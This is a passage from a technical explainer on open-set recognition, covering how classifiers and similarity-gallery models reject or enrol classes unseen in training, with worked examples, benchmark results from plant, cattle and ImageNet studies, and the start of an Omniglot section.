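# Open-set recognition when new classes appear after deployment: how one-shot similarity models handle categories never seen in training

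## Known classes, new classes and similarity scores

Open-set recognition is the task of identifying inputs, such as photographs, when some of them belong to classes the system cannot name. Ordinary classification assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of the open-set problem, though face recognition evaluators had already worked on versions of it. An open-set system has to identify inputs from the classes it knows and reject the rest. A stricter rule for rejecting inputs also rejects some that the system could have named.

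Plant identification apps receive photos of species outside their lists every day. Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API*, report that Pl@ntNet, an app with 9 million registered users, covers 85,000 species. Scientists know some 350,000 species of vascular plants (roughly, everything but mosses and algae), according to the Global Plant Council's *State of the World's Plants and Fungi report*, and as many as 100,000 more still lack a formal name. The app therefore covers at most about a quarter of the known species. People mostly photograph common plants, so the share of their pictures that show unlisted species must be much smaller than three quarters, though still above zero.

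Suppose a walker photographs an orchid that is not on a plant app's list. If the app returns the name of some other plant, that is a false acceptance. If it returns "unknown", that is a correct rejection. Somebody can also add a labelled example of the orchid beforehand, which is called enrolment. This turns the orchid from an unknown class into a known one, and the app may then name it correctly. A known class is any class that the system can name, whether it learned the class in training or somebody added examples later.

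Open-set recognition is easy to confuse with two related problems. In the first, the style or quality of the pictures changes but the classes stay the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs sitting on grass that then receives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. It should still answer "dog", whereas a classifier of cats and dogs should reject a fox. In the second, zero-shot naming, people list the new classes in advance and describe them in words, without example pictures. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, point out that this list is itself fixed, so the model cannot name a class that nobody listed.

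### A fixed list of outputs

A standard classifier has one output per training class. For each input, it computes a raw score for every class, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of them all. The resulting probabilities add up to one across the training classes. For example, a classifier trained on daisies, poppies and thistles might give a photograph raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 respectively. The powers are then 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

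Now suppose that an orchid, which matches none of the classes, gets raw scores of −6, −9 and −10. The probabilities are the same as before because they depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so the classifier still gives "daisy" a probability of 94%. Real networks may not go wrong this badly, but nothing in the calculation prevents it, and there is no output for "none of these". Open space risk is the formal literature's term for the danger of assigning a known class to an input that lies far from all the training data.

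One remedy is to discard any name whose score falls below a threshold. Bourel and colleagues advise ecologists who send photographs to Pl@ntNet automatically to accept only scores above 0.8 for a strict species inventory, and to lower the threshold to about 0.5 for exploratory work, where missing a plant is worse than naming a wrong one. They also report that, in a set of 2,424 photographs of a wasp, the software found a flower in 1,633 but gave a plant name scoring above 0.5 for only 708 of those. The 925 discarded photographs probably include both poor photographs of listed plants and photographs of plants not on the list, and the score does not separate the two.

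The list grows only when the developers train a new model. iNaturalist is a site where people post and identify photographs of wild organisms. According to its help page *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species needs at least 100 photographs and 60 observations before it can enter training. The site tries to release a new model every month, and iNaturalist (2026) announced one in May with over 1,300 new taxa (species or broader groups). Until a species is included, its records can accumulate under the name of a similar one. In a comment on iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa* (2022), a user described spending a good deal of time separating records of the plant *Crassula colligata* from those of a very similar species that was already in the model. The new release included *C. colligata*.

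### A gallery of examples

A similarity model keeps the class list outside the network. The network only turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and is trained to place inputs of the same class close together. BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026), in *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, built such a system for cattle, whose muzzles carry a pattern of ridges and beads much like a fingerprint. Each animal is a class. The network turns a muzzle photograph into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. To enrol an animal, the system averages the embeddings of a few of its photographs and stores the result in the gallery. It compares the embedding of each new photograph, called a query, with every stored vector. If the best match reaches the threshold, the system returns that animal's name. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

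Adding a class therefore means storing one more vector, without changing the network. Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026) chose this design in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* because they would have to retrain the whole model for each new user if they used a conventional classifier of finger and hand veins.

Every query has a best match in any gallery, even when the gallery does not contain its class. A photograph of a shoe, compared with a gallery of cows, would still have a nearest cow. Rejecting unknown classes therefore requires a rule in addition to the gallery, usually a threshold on the similarity score.

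A toy version in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the gallery hold one example each of daisy at (1, 0), poppy at (0, 1) and thistle at (−0.8, −0.6). A new daisy photograph comes out of the network as (4.8, 1.4). The length of that vector is √(4.8² + 1.4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.96, 0.28). The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

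When both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the score is their dot product. The query's score against the daisy in the gallery is 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96. The model maps an orchid, which is not in the gallery, to the vector (0.6, 0.8).

| Query | Daisy (1, 0) | Poppy (0, 1) | Thistle (−0.8, −0.6) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy photograph (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.94 | daisy, 0.96 |
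| Orchid photograph (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.96 | poppy, 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the system identifies the daisy and rejects the orchid, but with a threshold of 0.75, it labels the orchid as a poppy.

Now somebody enrols the orchid by storing (0.6, 0.8) under its name. A second orchid photograph, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.96 against the stored orchid, 0.80 against the daisy and 0.60 against the poppy, so the system names it correctly. The daisy photograph still matches the daisy best, since it scores only 0.80 against the orchid. Without the enrolment, the second orchid photograph would have matched the daisy best, while the first matched the poppy best, so photographs of the same unknown class can match different known classes.

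Enrolment works this neatly only if the network places orchids near one another without having trained on any. BC and colleagues tested this with two different networks by enrolling animals that they had kept out of training. With one enrolment photograph, the right animal was the best match for 91% to 93% of its other photographs, and with eight, for 97%. For animals already in the gallery, the figure stayed above 99%. Fewer queries both matched the right animal and scored high enough to be named, only 76% to 78% with one enrolment photograph and 88% to 89% with eight. The system returned the other correctly matched photographs as unknown. These results come from one American herd, so they are weak evidence about other farms.

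### Two errors and a moving threshold

A false acceptance labels an input from an unknown class as a known class, and a false rejection labels an input from a known class as "unknown". The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown inputs that score at or above the threshold, and the false rejection rate is the share of known inputs that score below it. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that open-set face identification has no standard terminology, and that the American standards agency NIST reports these errors as false positives and misses. Neither rate counts a known input that clears the threshold under the wrong name, such as a daisy labeled as a poppy.

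In an example with six queries, the three from known classes have best similarity scores of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.70, and the three from unknown classes have best scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The errors change as the threshold moves.

| Threshold | Known inputs rejected | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.82 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
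| 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

No threshold brings both errors to zero, because the unknown input at 0.80 outscores the known one at 0.70.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the whole table without choosing a row. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The three known and three unknown inputs form 9 pairs. The known inputs at 0.96 and 0.85 score higher than all three unknown inputs, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than those at 0.60 and 0.40 but lower than the one at 0.80. The known input scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation would give 1, and uninformative scores would give about 0.5.

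*OpenworldAUC* (2025) points out that AUROC ignores whether the system names accepted inputs correctly. If the system had called the daisy at 0.96 a poppy, the AUROC would still be 8/9. Pilarek and colleagues therefore also report the open-set classification rate, which plots the share of known inputs that the system names correctly against the share of unknown inputs it accepts, as the threshold changes.

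AUROC also doesn't help in choosing the threshold, which is difficult because the unknown classes are by definition missing at that stage. The usual solution is to leave some classes out of the gallery and treat them as unknown. BC and colleagues set their thresholds on 50 animals left out in this way, aiming for a false acceptance rate of 1%, and then tested the thresholds on 75 other animals that the system had never seen. The false acceptance rate was 1.03% for their own network and 2.44% for MegaDescriptor-L, a large network for recognising individual animals, although MegaDescriptor-L had the better AUROC (0.996 against 0.992). They recommend setting a new threshold on each farm.

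Some unknown inputs will get past any reasonable threshold. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study inputs that lie outside the known classes but so close to one of them that a classifier accepts them with high confidence. They find this failure across methods that apply a threshold to a single score, and stronger networks can make it worse. They instead test whether there is enough evidence to accept the input as a member of the predicted class, so the test can differ from class to class.

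### Closed-set and open-set tests

In a closed-set test, every input belongs to a known class, so never rejecting an input doesn't lower a system's score. An open-set test also includes inputs from unknown classes. The difference in accuracy between the two can be small. In the cattle study, BC and colleagues' own network identified the correct animal in 99.5% of photographs when every animal was enrolled. With the threshold set to accept 1% of unknown animals, it correctly identified 96.4% of the photographs of enrolled animals.

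*Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes a contest in which research teams trained systems on 1,000 western European species and ran them on 8,000 pictures that users had sent to Pl@ntNet. Of these, 4,633 showed one of the known species, and the other 3,367 showed plants from elsewhere, garden varieties, mushrooms, food, hands and other things. The organisers scored every system with and without the unknown pictures. They used mean average precision, which is higher when the pictures a system assigns to each species, ranked by confidence, have the correct ones at the top. The best system scored 0.827 without the unknown pictures and 0.742 with them. Rejection methods barely helped. For example, one team scored 0.738 with a separate network for rejecting unknown pictures and 0.736 without it.

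Current systems are far more accurate than these 2016 ones, but the organisers' follow-up experiment is still useful. Unknown pictures made up 42% of their test, and they suspected that the share in a real stream of queries could be much higher, so they gradually removed pictures of known species. When only a quarter of the pictures showed a known species, no system scored above 0.45.

The share of queries that are unknown accounts for much of that drop. Suppose a system accepts and correctly names 90% of known inputs and wrongly accepts 10% of unknown ones. If 900 of 1,000 queries are known, it gives 810 right names and 10 wrong ones. If only 100 are known, it gives 90 right names and 90 wrong ones. The two error rates and the AUROC are the same in both cases, but in the second case half of the names are wrong.

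## ImageNet classifiers shown categories they were not trained on

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Its standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, such as hammerhead sharks, baseballs and scuba divers. The full database has thousands more classes, so researchers can show a classifier trained on the standard version photographs from classes it was not trained on and count how many it rejects. This test has no enrolment step, so each rejection depends entirely on the classifier's scores for its known classes.

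### Openness and open space risk

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to express how many unknown classes a test contains. They called it openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a classifier trains on six classes and the test contains only those six, openness is 0. Adding four unknown classes to the test raises it to 1 − √(12/16), or 13%, and a test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes has an openness of 57%. The formula only counts classes, regardless of how similar they are. Testing six dog breeds against four other breeds therefore gives the same openness as testing them against four kinds of truck, though the first test is surely harder.

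Scheirer and colleagues also gave a formula for open space risk:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the system assigns x to the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, the region far from the training examples, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the examples. The risk is the share of the region assigned to the class that lies in O.

Suppose the input is a single measurement, all the training daisies lie between 4 and 6, and everything outside 3 to 7 counts as open space. A rule that answers "daisy" from 3 to 8 accepts a stretch of length 5, of which 1 is open space, so its risk is 0.2. If measurements run to 100, a rule that answers "daisy" for everything above 3 accepts a stretch of length 97, of which 93 is open space, so its risk is 0.96. If they run to 1,000, its risk is above 0.99.

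Ordinary classifiers tend to set no outer limit on a class. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate this with a boundary that separates dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon falls on the dog side, so the classifier labels it a dog, as it does anything else on that side, however far from any dog. Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, puts a second boundary behind the dogs and then moves both boundaries to balance open space risk against errors on the training data.

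A threshold on the softmax probability does not solve the problem of unseen categories. Suppose a classifier of daisies and poppies computes a raw score of 2x for daisy and 0 for poppy, where x is a feature of the input. The probability of daisy is then e^(2x) / (e^(2x) + 1). This is 90% at x = 1.1, 99.8% at x = 3, where the training daisies lie, and almost exactly 100% at x = 50. The input at 50 looks nothing like a daisy but gets the highest confidence of the three. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% raises the minimum accepted x from 1.1 to 2.3 but sets no maximum.

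Bendale and Boult (2015) make the same argument for deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Increasing the largest raw score always increases that class's probability and decreases the others, so nothing keeps the accepted region close to the training data. As evidence that this matters in real networks, whose scores have limits, they point to fooling images. Researchers generate these by adjusting pixels until a network assigns the image to a class with near certainty, although people see only patterns. Thresholds catch some unknown inputs, but according to Bendale and Boult only a small fraction get low probabilities. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, summarizes the objection as "uncertain is not unknown".

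### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's remedy, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained classifier without retraining the network. It uses the activation vector, the list of raw class scores that the network passes to softmax, and measures how far the whole pattern of scores is from normal. A photograph of a hammerhead, for example, usually also raises the scores for great white sharks, whales and large fish, and leaves those for birds and baseballs low. A fooling image built to be classified as a hammerhead raises the hammerhead score without reproducing the rest of this pattern.

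The preparation uses only training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, OpenMax averages their activation vectors into a mean activation vector, and then computes how far each image lies from that mean. It keeps the 20 largest distances and fits a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the strongest winds of each year. The curve has a shift τ, a scale λ and a shape κ. For a new image at distance d from the class mean, it gives

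W = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

W is close to 0 for an image at an ordinary distance and close to 1 for an image farther away than nearly all the training images. Each class has its own curve because some classes vary more than others.

At test time, OpenMax adjusts the ten classes with the highest raw scores. It multiplies the score of the class ranked i-th by 1 − ((10 − i)/10) × W, so the top class can lose up to 90% of its score, the second up to 80%, and the tenth nothing. (The printed algorithm uses 1 − W, which would penalise the most typical images, but the accompanying text calls for W.) OpenMax gives the total score removed to a new output, "unknown", and then applies softmax to all the outputs. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

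For example, suppose a daisy photograph and an orchid photograph both get raw scores of 6 for daisy and 3 for poppy. Softmax gives "daisy" 95% in both cases. The photographs lie at different distances from the daisy mean because their scores for the other classes, which this arithmetic omits, are different. Both lie far from the poppy mean, with W = 1.

| Photograph | W for daisy | New daisy score | New poppy score | Unknown score | Answer |
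|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 0.05 | 5.73 | 0.60 | 2.67 | daisy, 95% |
| Orchid | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.60 | 7.26 | unknown, 99.7% |

The total stays at 9 in each row, because OpenMax only moves score from the known classes to the unknown one.

Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability bounds open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. They note that cosine distance alone would not give this bound, since two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still lie far apart. Systems that compare embeddings with a gallery by cosine have the same weakness, at least before they scale the embeddings to length 1.

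The test used AlexNet, an early deep network that classified about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The test set combined 50,000 of those images with 15,000 photographs from 360 classes dropped from ImageNet after 2010 and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points over the 80,000 images. Compared with the network without any rejection, the gain was 9,847 images, or 12.3 points. The 1-vs-set machine, trained on the same raw scores, did much worse than OpenMax, scoring 0.407 against 0.595 on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

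These gains start from a low baseline. A network that correctly classifies 57% of the 50,000 known-class images and never rejects anything is right on about 36% of this mixture. Answering "unknown" every time would be right on 37.5%, and OpenMax is right on roughly 48%. Half of the unknown images were fooling images, which OpenMax is especially good at rejecting but which a plant app, for example, would rarely receive.

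Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another species of shark, because the activation vector then lies near a class mean. Such classes can appear in everyday use. The proof doesn't rule out these failures because it limits only what the system accepts far from the training data.

### The largest raw score

Over the next few years, researchers proposed many other open-set methods, most of which beat a softmax threshold by a wide margin in their own tests. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that the softmax baseline in these comparisons was badly trained, so they retrained it with current techniques. They also tried a different score.

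The usual baseline score is the maximum softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues replaced it with the maximum logit score, where a logit is a raw score. In the earlier example, the daisy had raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the orchid had −6, −9 and −10. Softmax gives both a maximum probability of 94%, but their largest raw scores are 4 and −6, so any threshold between those accepts the daisy and rejects the orchid.

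Raw scores separate known from unknown classes in real networks because training changes the lengths of the embeddings. In a standard classifier, the raw score for a class is the dot product of the image's embedding with a list of weights for that class, so a longer embedding gives a larger score. The network can lower its training loss by lengthening the embeddings of images it already classifies correctly and shortening those of images it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Embeddings of known and unknown classes had similar lengths at the start of training, but those of the known classes had grown much longer by the end. Length alone worked well as a score for telling the two groups apart.

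A maximum logit score still doesn't bound open space risk. In the daisy and poppy example above, the raw score 2x grows without limit as x grows. The advantage of the maximum logit score is empirical, and Vaze and colleagues tested it on six small benchmarks. Results for two of them are below, with AUROC averaged over five choices of the known classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes, 20 known and 180 unknown.

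| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, as earlier papers reported it | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| OpenHybrid, the best earlier method on both | 0.950 | 0.793 |
| Maximum softmax, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.830 |

Better training alone raised the maximum softmax baseline on Tiny ImageNet by 25 points, and switching to the maximum logit score added 0.3. The earlier maximum softmax results came from networks trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 600 here. The new score mattered more on CIFAR-10. Across all six benchmarks, the maximum logit score was on average 0.7 points better than the best previous results.

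### Does accuracy on known classes predict rejection?

Vaze and colleagues also reported that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy have higher AUROC. On the small benchmarks, the correlation between the two was 0.95. Part of this correlation comes from pooling datasets that differ in difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell apart from digits that were missing from training, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. The results on Tiny ImageNet alone are better evidence, because there they kept the same network and changed only the training recipe. Accuracy rose from 64% to 85%, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84, and the correlation was 0.93.

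They then tested networks of several designs, all trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for the set most similar to the known classes and 0.63 for the least similar set. Among the ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets. A user choosing between two ResNets could therefore safely take the more accurate one, but accuracy is a poorer guide when the designs differ.

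Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the predictions it makes with probability p are right. For example, it is right about 800 of 1,000 photographs that it labels with 80% confidence. With unlimited data, only a perfectly calibrated classifier reaches the minimum of the usual training loss. Vaze and colleagues assume that a network's error on test images rises and falls with the loss it would have on unlimited data. If so, more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a better sign of a problem, such as an image from a new class.

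The correlation is well measured, but this explanation for it is tentative. It assumes that new classes get low confidence, whereas calibration only concerns photographs from known classes. A classifier of daisies, poppies and thistles could be right about 94% of the flowers that it calls daisies with 94% confidence, and still call every orchid a daisy with 94% confidence. *Learning and the Unknown* warns about this case. The explanation also concerns softmax probabilities, but the score that Vaze and colleagues recommend is not a probability.

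### Near and distant unknown classes

The older benchmarks drew unknown classes at random or from another dataset. A network trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks might have to reject bees and babies, which it could do using differences in colour or texture. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

For ImageNet, they used the tree of categories that the database is built on, in which an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. They measured the distance between two classes as the number of steps between them in the tree. For each candidate class outside the standard 1,000, they added up its distances to all 1,000, then picked 1,000 classes with high totals for the easy set and 1,000 with low totals for the hard set. Because the total covers every known class, a candidate can count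 as easy even if it is nearly identical to one known class and far from the other 999.

They could measure similarity between classes more precisely for birds, because the CUB dataset labels each photograph of its 200 species for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They computed how often each attribute occurs in each species, kept 100 species as known, and sorted the others by how closely their attributes match those of a known species. They treated aircraft and car models similarly.

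AUROC does not penalize wrong names for known birds, so Vaze and colleagues also report the open-set classification rate (OSCR) as a single number, the area under the curve of correctly named known inputs against accepted unknown ones. In a small test, OSCR can be calculated by counting pairs, as with AUROC, but a pair counts only if its known input is correctly named. In the earlier example with six queries, OSCR equals the AUROC, 8/9, if all three known inputs have the right names. If the system misnames the input that scored 0.96, its three pairs no longer count, and OSCR falls to 5/9. OSCR can never be higher than the AUROC or the closed-set accuracy.

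The table below gives results for the maximum logit score with a ResNet-50. For birds and aircraft, the hard column includes the medium set.

| Known classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | OSCR, easy | OSCR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.868 | 0.798 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.634 |

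On ImageNet, AUROC fell by about 6 points when the unknown classes were close to the known ones rather than distant. It fell by only about 0.6 points when Vaze and colleagues raised the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, which increases openness from 18% to 59%. Openness measures only the number of unknown classes, but their similarity to the known classes matters much more.

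*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) grades unknown classes by how many steps, from one to seven, separate them from the known classes in a hierarchy of labels. It uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a nearby new class for a known one. Chen, Xiao and Fang's 2026 work on near-known inputs suggests that the problem remains.

Each ImageNet set pairs 50,000 photographs of known classes with 50,000 of unknown ones. This balance is typical of open-set tests, according to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Real queries may be far less balanced, as the organisers of the plant contest suspected.

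### What the score measures

In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit score works. Each number in an embedding responds to some pattern in the image, such as fur or a wheel. According to the hypothesis, this score is low for a new class because the image lacks the patterns of the known classes, not because the network detects anything new.

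In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, photographs of known classes produced about ten embedding values above 1, compared with about six for photographs of unknown classes. The embeddings of new classes therefore bunch together near the centre of the space, which also matters for skin lesions.

They then trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and kept seven others as unknown. They blurred only the object in each photograph to find which of the classifier's internal numbers respond to the object itself. In 857 photographs of unknown objects, nearly all the variation in the largest raw score came from the numbers that normally respond to a known object and raise its score. For the photograph with the lowest score, weak responses from these numbers lowered the score by 6.2. The next largest effect, 1.1, came from numbers that normally stay low when a known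 object is present.

If the hypothesis is right, the score should lead to two kinds of error. Hiding part of a daisy behind a leaf removes familiar patterns, so the system may reject the daisy. When an orchid is photographed among daisies, the daisy patterns are still present, so the system may label the photo "daisy". These errors are compatible with Vaze and colleagues' correlation, because a more accurate network may detect familiar patterns more reliably. Under the hypothesis, however, raising accuracy further would not remove them.

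The correlation has exceptions. Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, trained networks on Tiny ImageNet with several kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety. MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, so that one training image might be 70% cat and 30% truck. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. In all seven networks tested, both methods raised closed-set accuracy but lowered AUROC. The worst case was VGG-13, an older design, in which MixUp raised accuracy from 80.7% to 83.1% and lowered AUROC from 0.805 to 0.730. In a ResNet-50, MixUp raised accuracy by half a percentage point and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. Augmentations that alter a single photograph, such as masking part of it, improved both measures slightly.

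Jia and colleagues trace the loss to shorter embeddings. Blended images teach the network to give moderate scores to two classes at once, which shortens the embeddings of known classes and brings them closer in length to those of unknown ones. This fits Vaze and colleagues' account of why raw scores work. It also shows that two networks with similar accuracy can differ in how well they reject new classes, depending on how they reached that accuracy.

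### Re-evaluations in 2024 and 2025

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared methods from open-set recognition with methods for detecting images from an entirely different dataset. Two scores that depend on the length of the embedding, the maximum logit (the highest raw score) and the energy score, did best most consistently on both small and large datasets. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of *e* raised to each logit, and it is usually close to the maximum logit.

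Outlier Exposure works well on small datasets but did less well on ImageNet. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown extra images from outside them. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with this method reached an average AUROC of 0.986 at detecting images from other datasets. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with photographs of places as the extra images, the method averaged 0.808, while ordinary training with the maximum logit averaged 0.841. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success largely to overlap between the extra images and the test images. It is hard to collect extra images that resemble every new class a 1,000-class system might meet.

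They also report that accuracy and detection rise together on small datasets but move in opposite directions on large ones. This finding and the 0.88 correlation on ImageNet can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Vaze and colleagues varied the design of the network, while the plot behind the later finding compares four ways of training, two of them versions of Outlier Exposure. Neither result supports a general rule that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting unseen categories.

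Wang and colleagues' results for MixUp agree only in part with those of Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues conclude that MixUp harms scores based on length, and the maximum logit's average AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.866 for images from other datasets. For unknown classes, however, it rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907. These results are for a ResNet-18, which also lost very little from MixUp in Jia and colleagues' tests. The large losses in those tests occurred in the VGG networks, so the harm to open-set recognition seems to depend heavily on the network's design.

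*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) showed that open-set performance varies greatly from one known class to another, a problem that averages over all classes can hide. A single threshold may therefore work well for baseballs and badly for sharks. Like OpenMax, GHOST models each known class separately. It fits a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions, to the embeddings of each class, and it has no settings to tune. OpenMax has several, and Bendale and Boult suggest choosing them using a sample of unknown images, which a developer may not have.

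### Pretrained networks and classes that only seem unknown

All of these tests require the unknown classes to be new to the network. That was easy to ensure when researchers trained each network from scratch. Developers now usually start from a network already trained on a much larger collection, which may include the "unknown" classes.

Vaze and colleagues found that ViT, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, rejected unknown ImageNet classes better than its accuracy predicted. But ViT had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet from which they had drawn the unknown classes, and only afterwards on the 1,000 known ones. It had therefore already learned from labelled photographs of the unknown classes, although it no longer had outputs for them. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, they started from a network trained without labels on photographs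 of places instead of the usual one trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes.

Whether such overlap spoils a test depends on what the test is for. If an app will mostly receive ordinary objects that its developers left off the list, a network already trained on images containing those objects gives a fair test. If the test is meant to estimate how the network would handle a newly discovered species, or a product that nobody has made yet, the result will probably be too favourable.

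CLIP was trained on captioned images from the internet, so it is almost impossible to rule out that its training data included the unknown classes. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The study trained only a final layer on top of each pretrained network, using six CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer and dogs), and treated frogs, horses, ships and trucks as unknown. CLIP reached an OSCR of about 0.83, ConvNeXt-Tiny 0.59 and ResNet-50 0.50. With the threshold set to reject 95% of the unknown images, the energy score kept 62% of the known images for CLIP and about 15% for each of the other two.

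Pictures of frogs, horses, ships and trucks are common on the internet, so CLIP almost certainly trained on many of them. Bhatti and colleagues do not discuss this. But the overlap can't fully explain the gap, since ImageNet also contains frogs, ships and trucks, and the two networks pretrained on it did poorly. That may have more to do with the tiny pictures, which neither network had been adapted to handle. The small network that Vaze and colleagues trained from scratch on six CIFAR-10 classes had an AUROC of 0.936, averaged over five choices of the six, while CLIP's best AUROC in *Open Horizons* was 0.880, for one choice. *Open Horizons* was a class project on one small dataset, so it is better evidence about these three networks than about pretraining in general.

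In tests by Bhatti and colleagues, the performance of a rejection rule depended heavily on the embedding. One rule scored images by their distance from the nearest class mean, adjusted for the spread of the embeddings. The other used their distance from the nearest training images, as museum systems also do. Both rules had an AUROC of about 0.5 with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, no better than guessing, but about 0.88 with CLIP.

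CLIP can also name images without a trained final layer. It turns each class name into an embedding and gives the image the name whose embedding is most similar to its own. Users can make the list of names as long as they like, but this does not eliminate unknown classes. In 2024 Miller, Suenderhauf and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that models of this kind often gave an object missing from the list one of the names on it. When the researchers tuned a model to find most of the listed objects, many of its answers were wrong, and when they tuned it for correct answers, it missed many objects. Adding more names did not solve the problem, because a list of names, like a gallery, always contains a best match.

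Large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in free text, can classify images without a list of class names. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (2025) tested 13 of them this way on ten datasets. They did better than CLIP-style methods that also worked without a fixed list, but worse than CLIP when it had the correct list to choose from.

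## Naming handwritten characters from one example: Omniglot

The ImageNet classifiers could reject a new class but had no way to learn its name. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, tests whether a system can name further drawings of a new character after seeing one example of it.

To make Omniglot, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*) took 1,623 printed characters in 50 alphabets from omniglot.com and had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Some alphabets are in everyday use, such as Korean and Greek, and some are invented, such as the one in the TV series *Futurama*. Twenty people drew each character once. ImageNet has fewer classes and far more pictures of each.

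Lake and colleagues set aside 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, for training and kept the other 20, with 659 characters, for testing. Because the split follows whole alphabets, a network never trains on characters from a test alphabet. They put the six most common alphabets, including Latin, Greek and Hebrew, in the training set, so the people they tested were less likely to already know the test characters.

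### Twin networks trained on pairs

In 2015 Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov tested a Siamese network on Omniglot. The design dates from the early 1990s, when researchers used it to check signatures. Kricheli (2021), in *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition*, goes through the 2015 version step by step. It consists of two copies of one network with the same weights. Each copy turns one drawing into an embedding, and the model then computes the probability that the two drawings show the same character:

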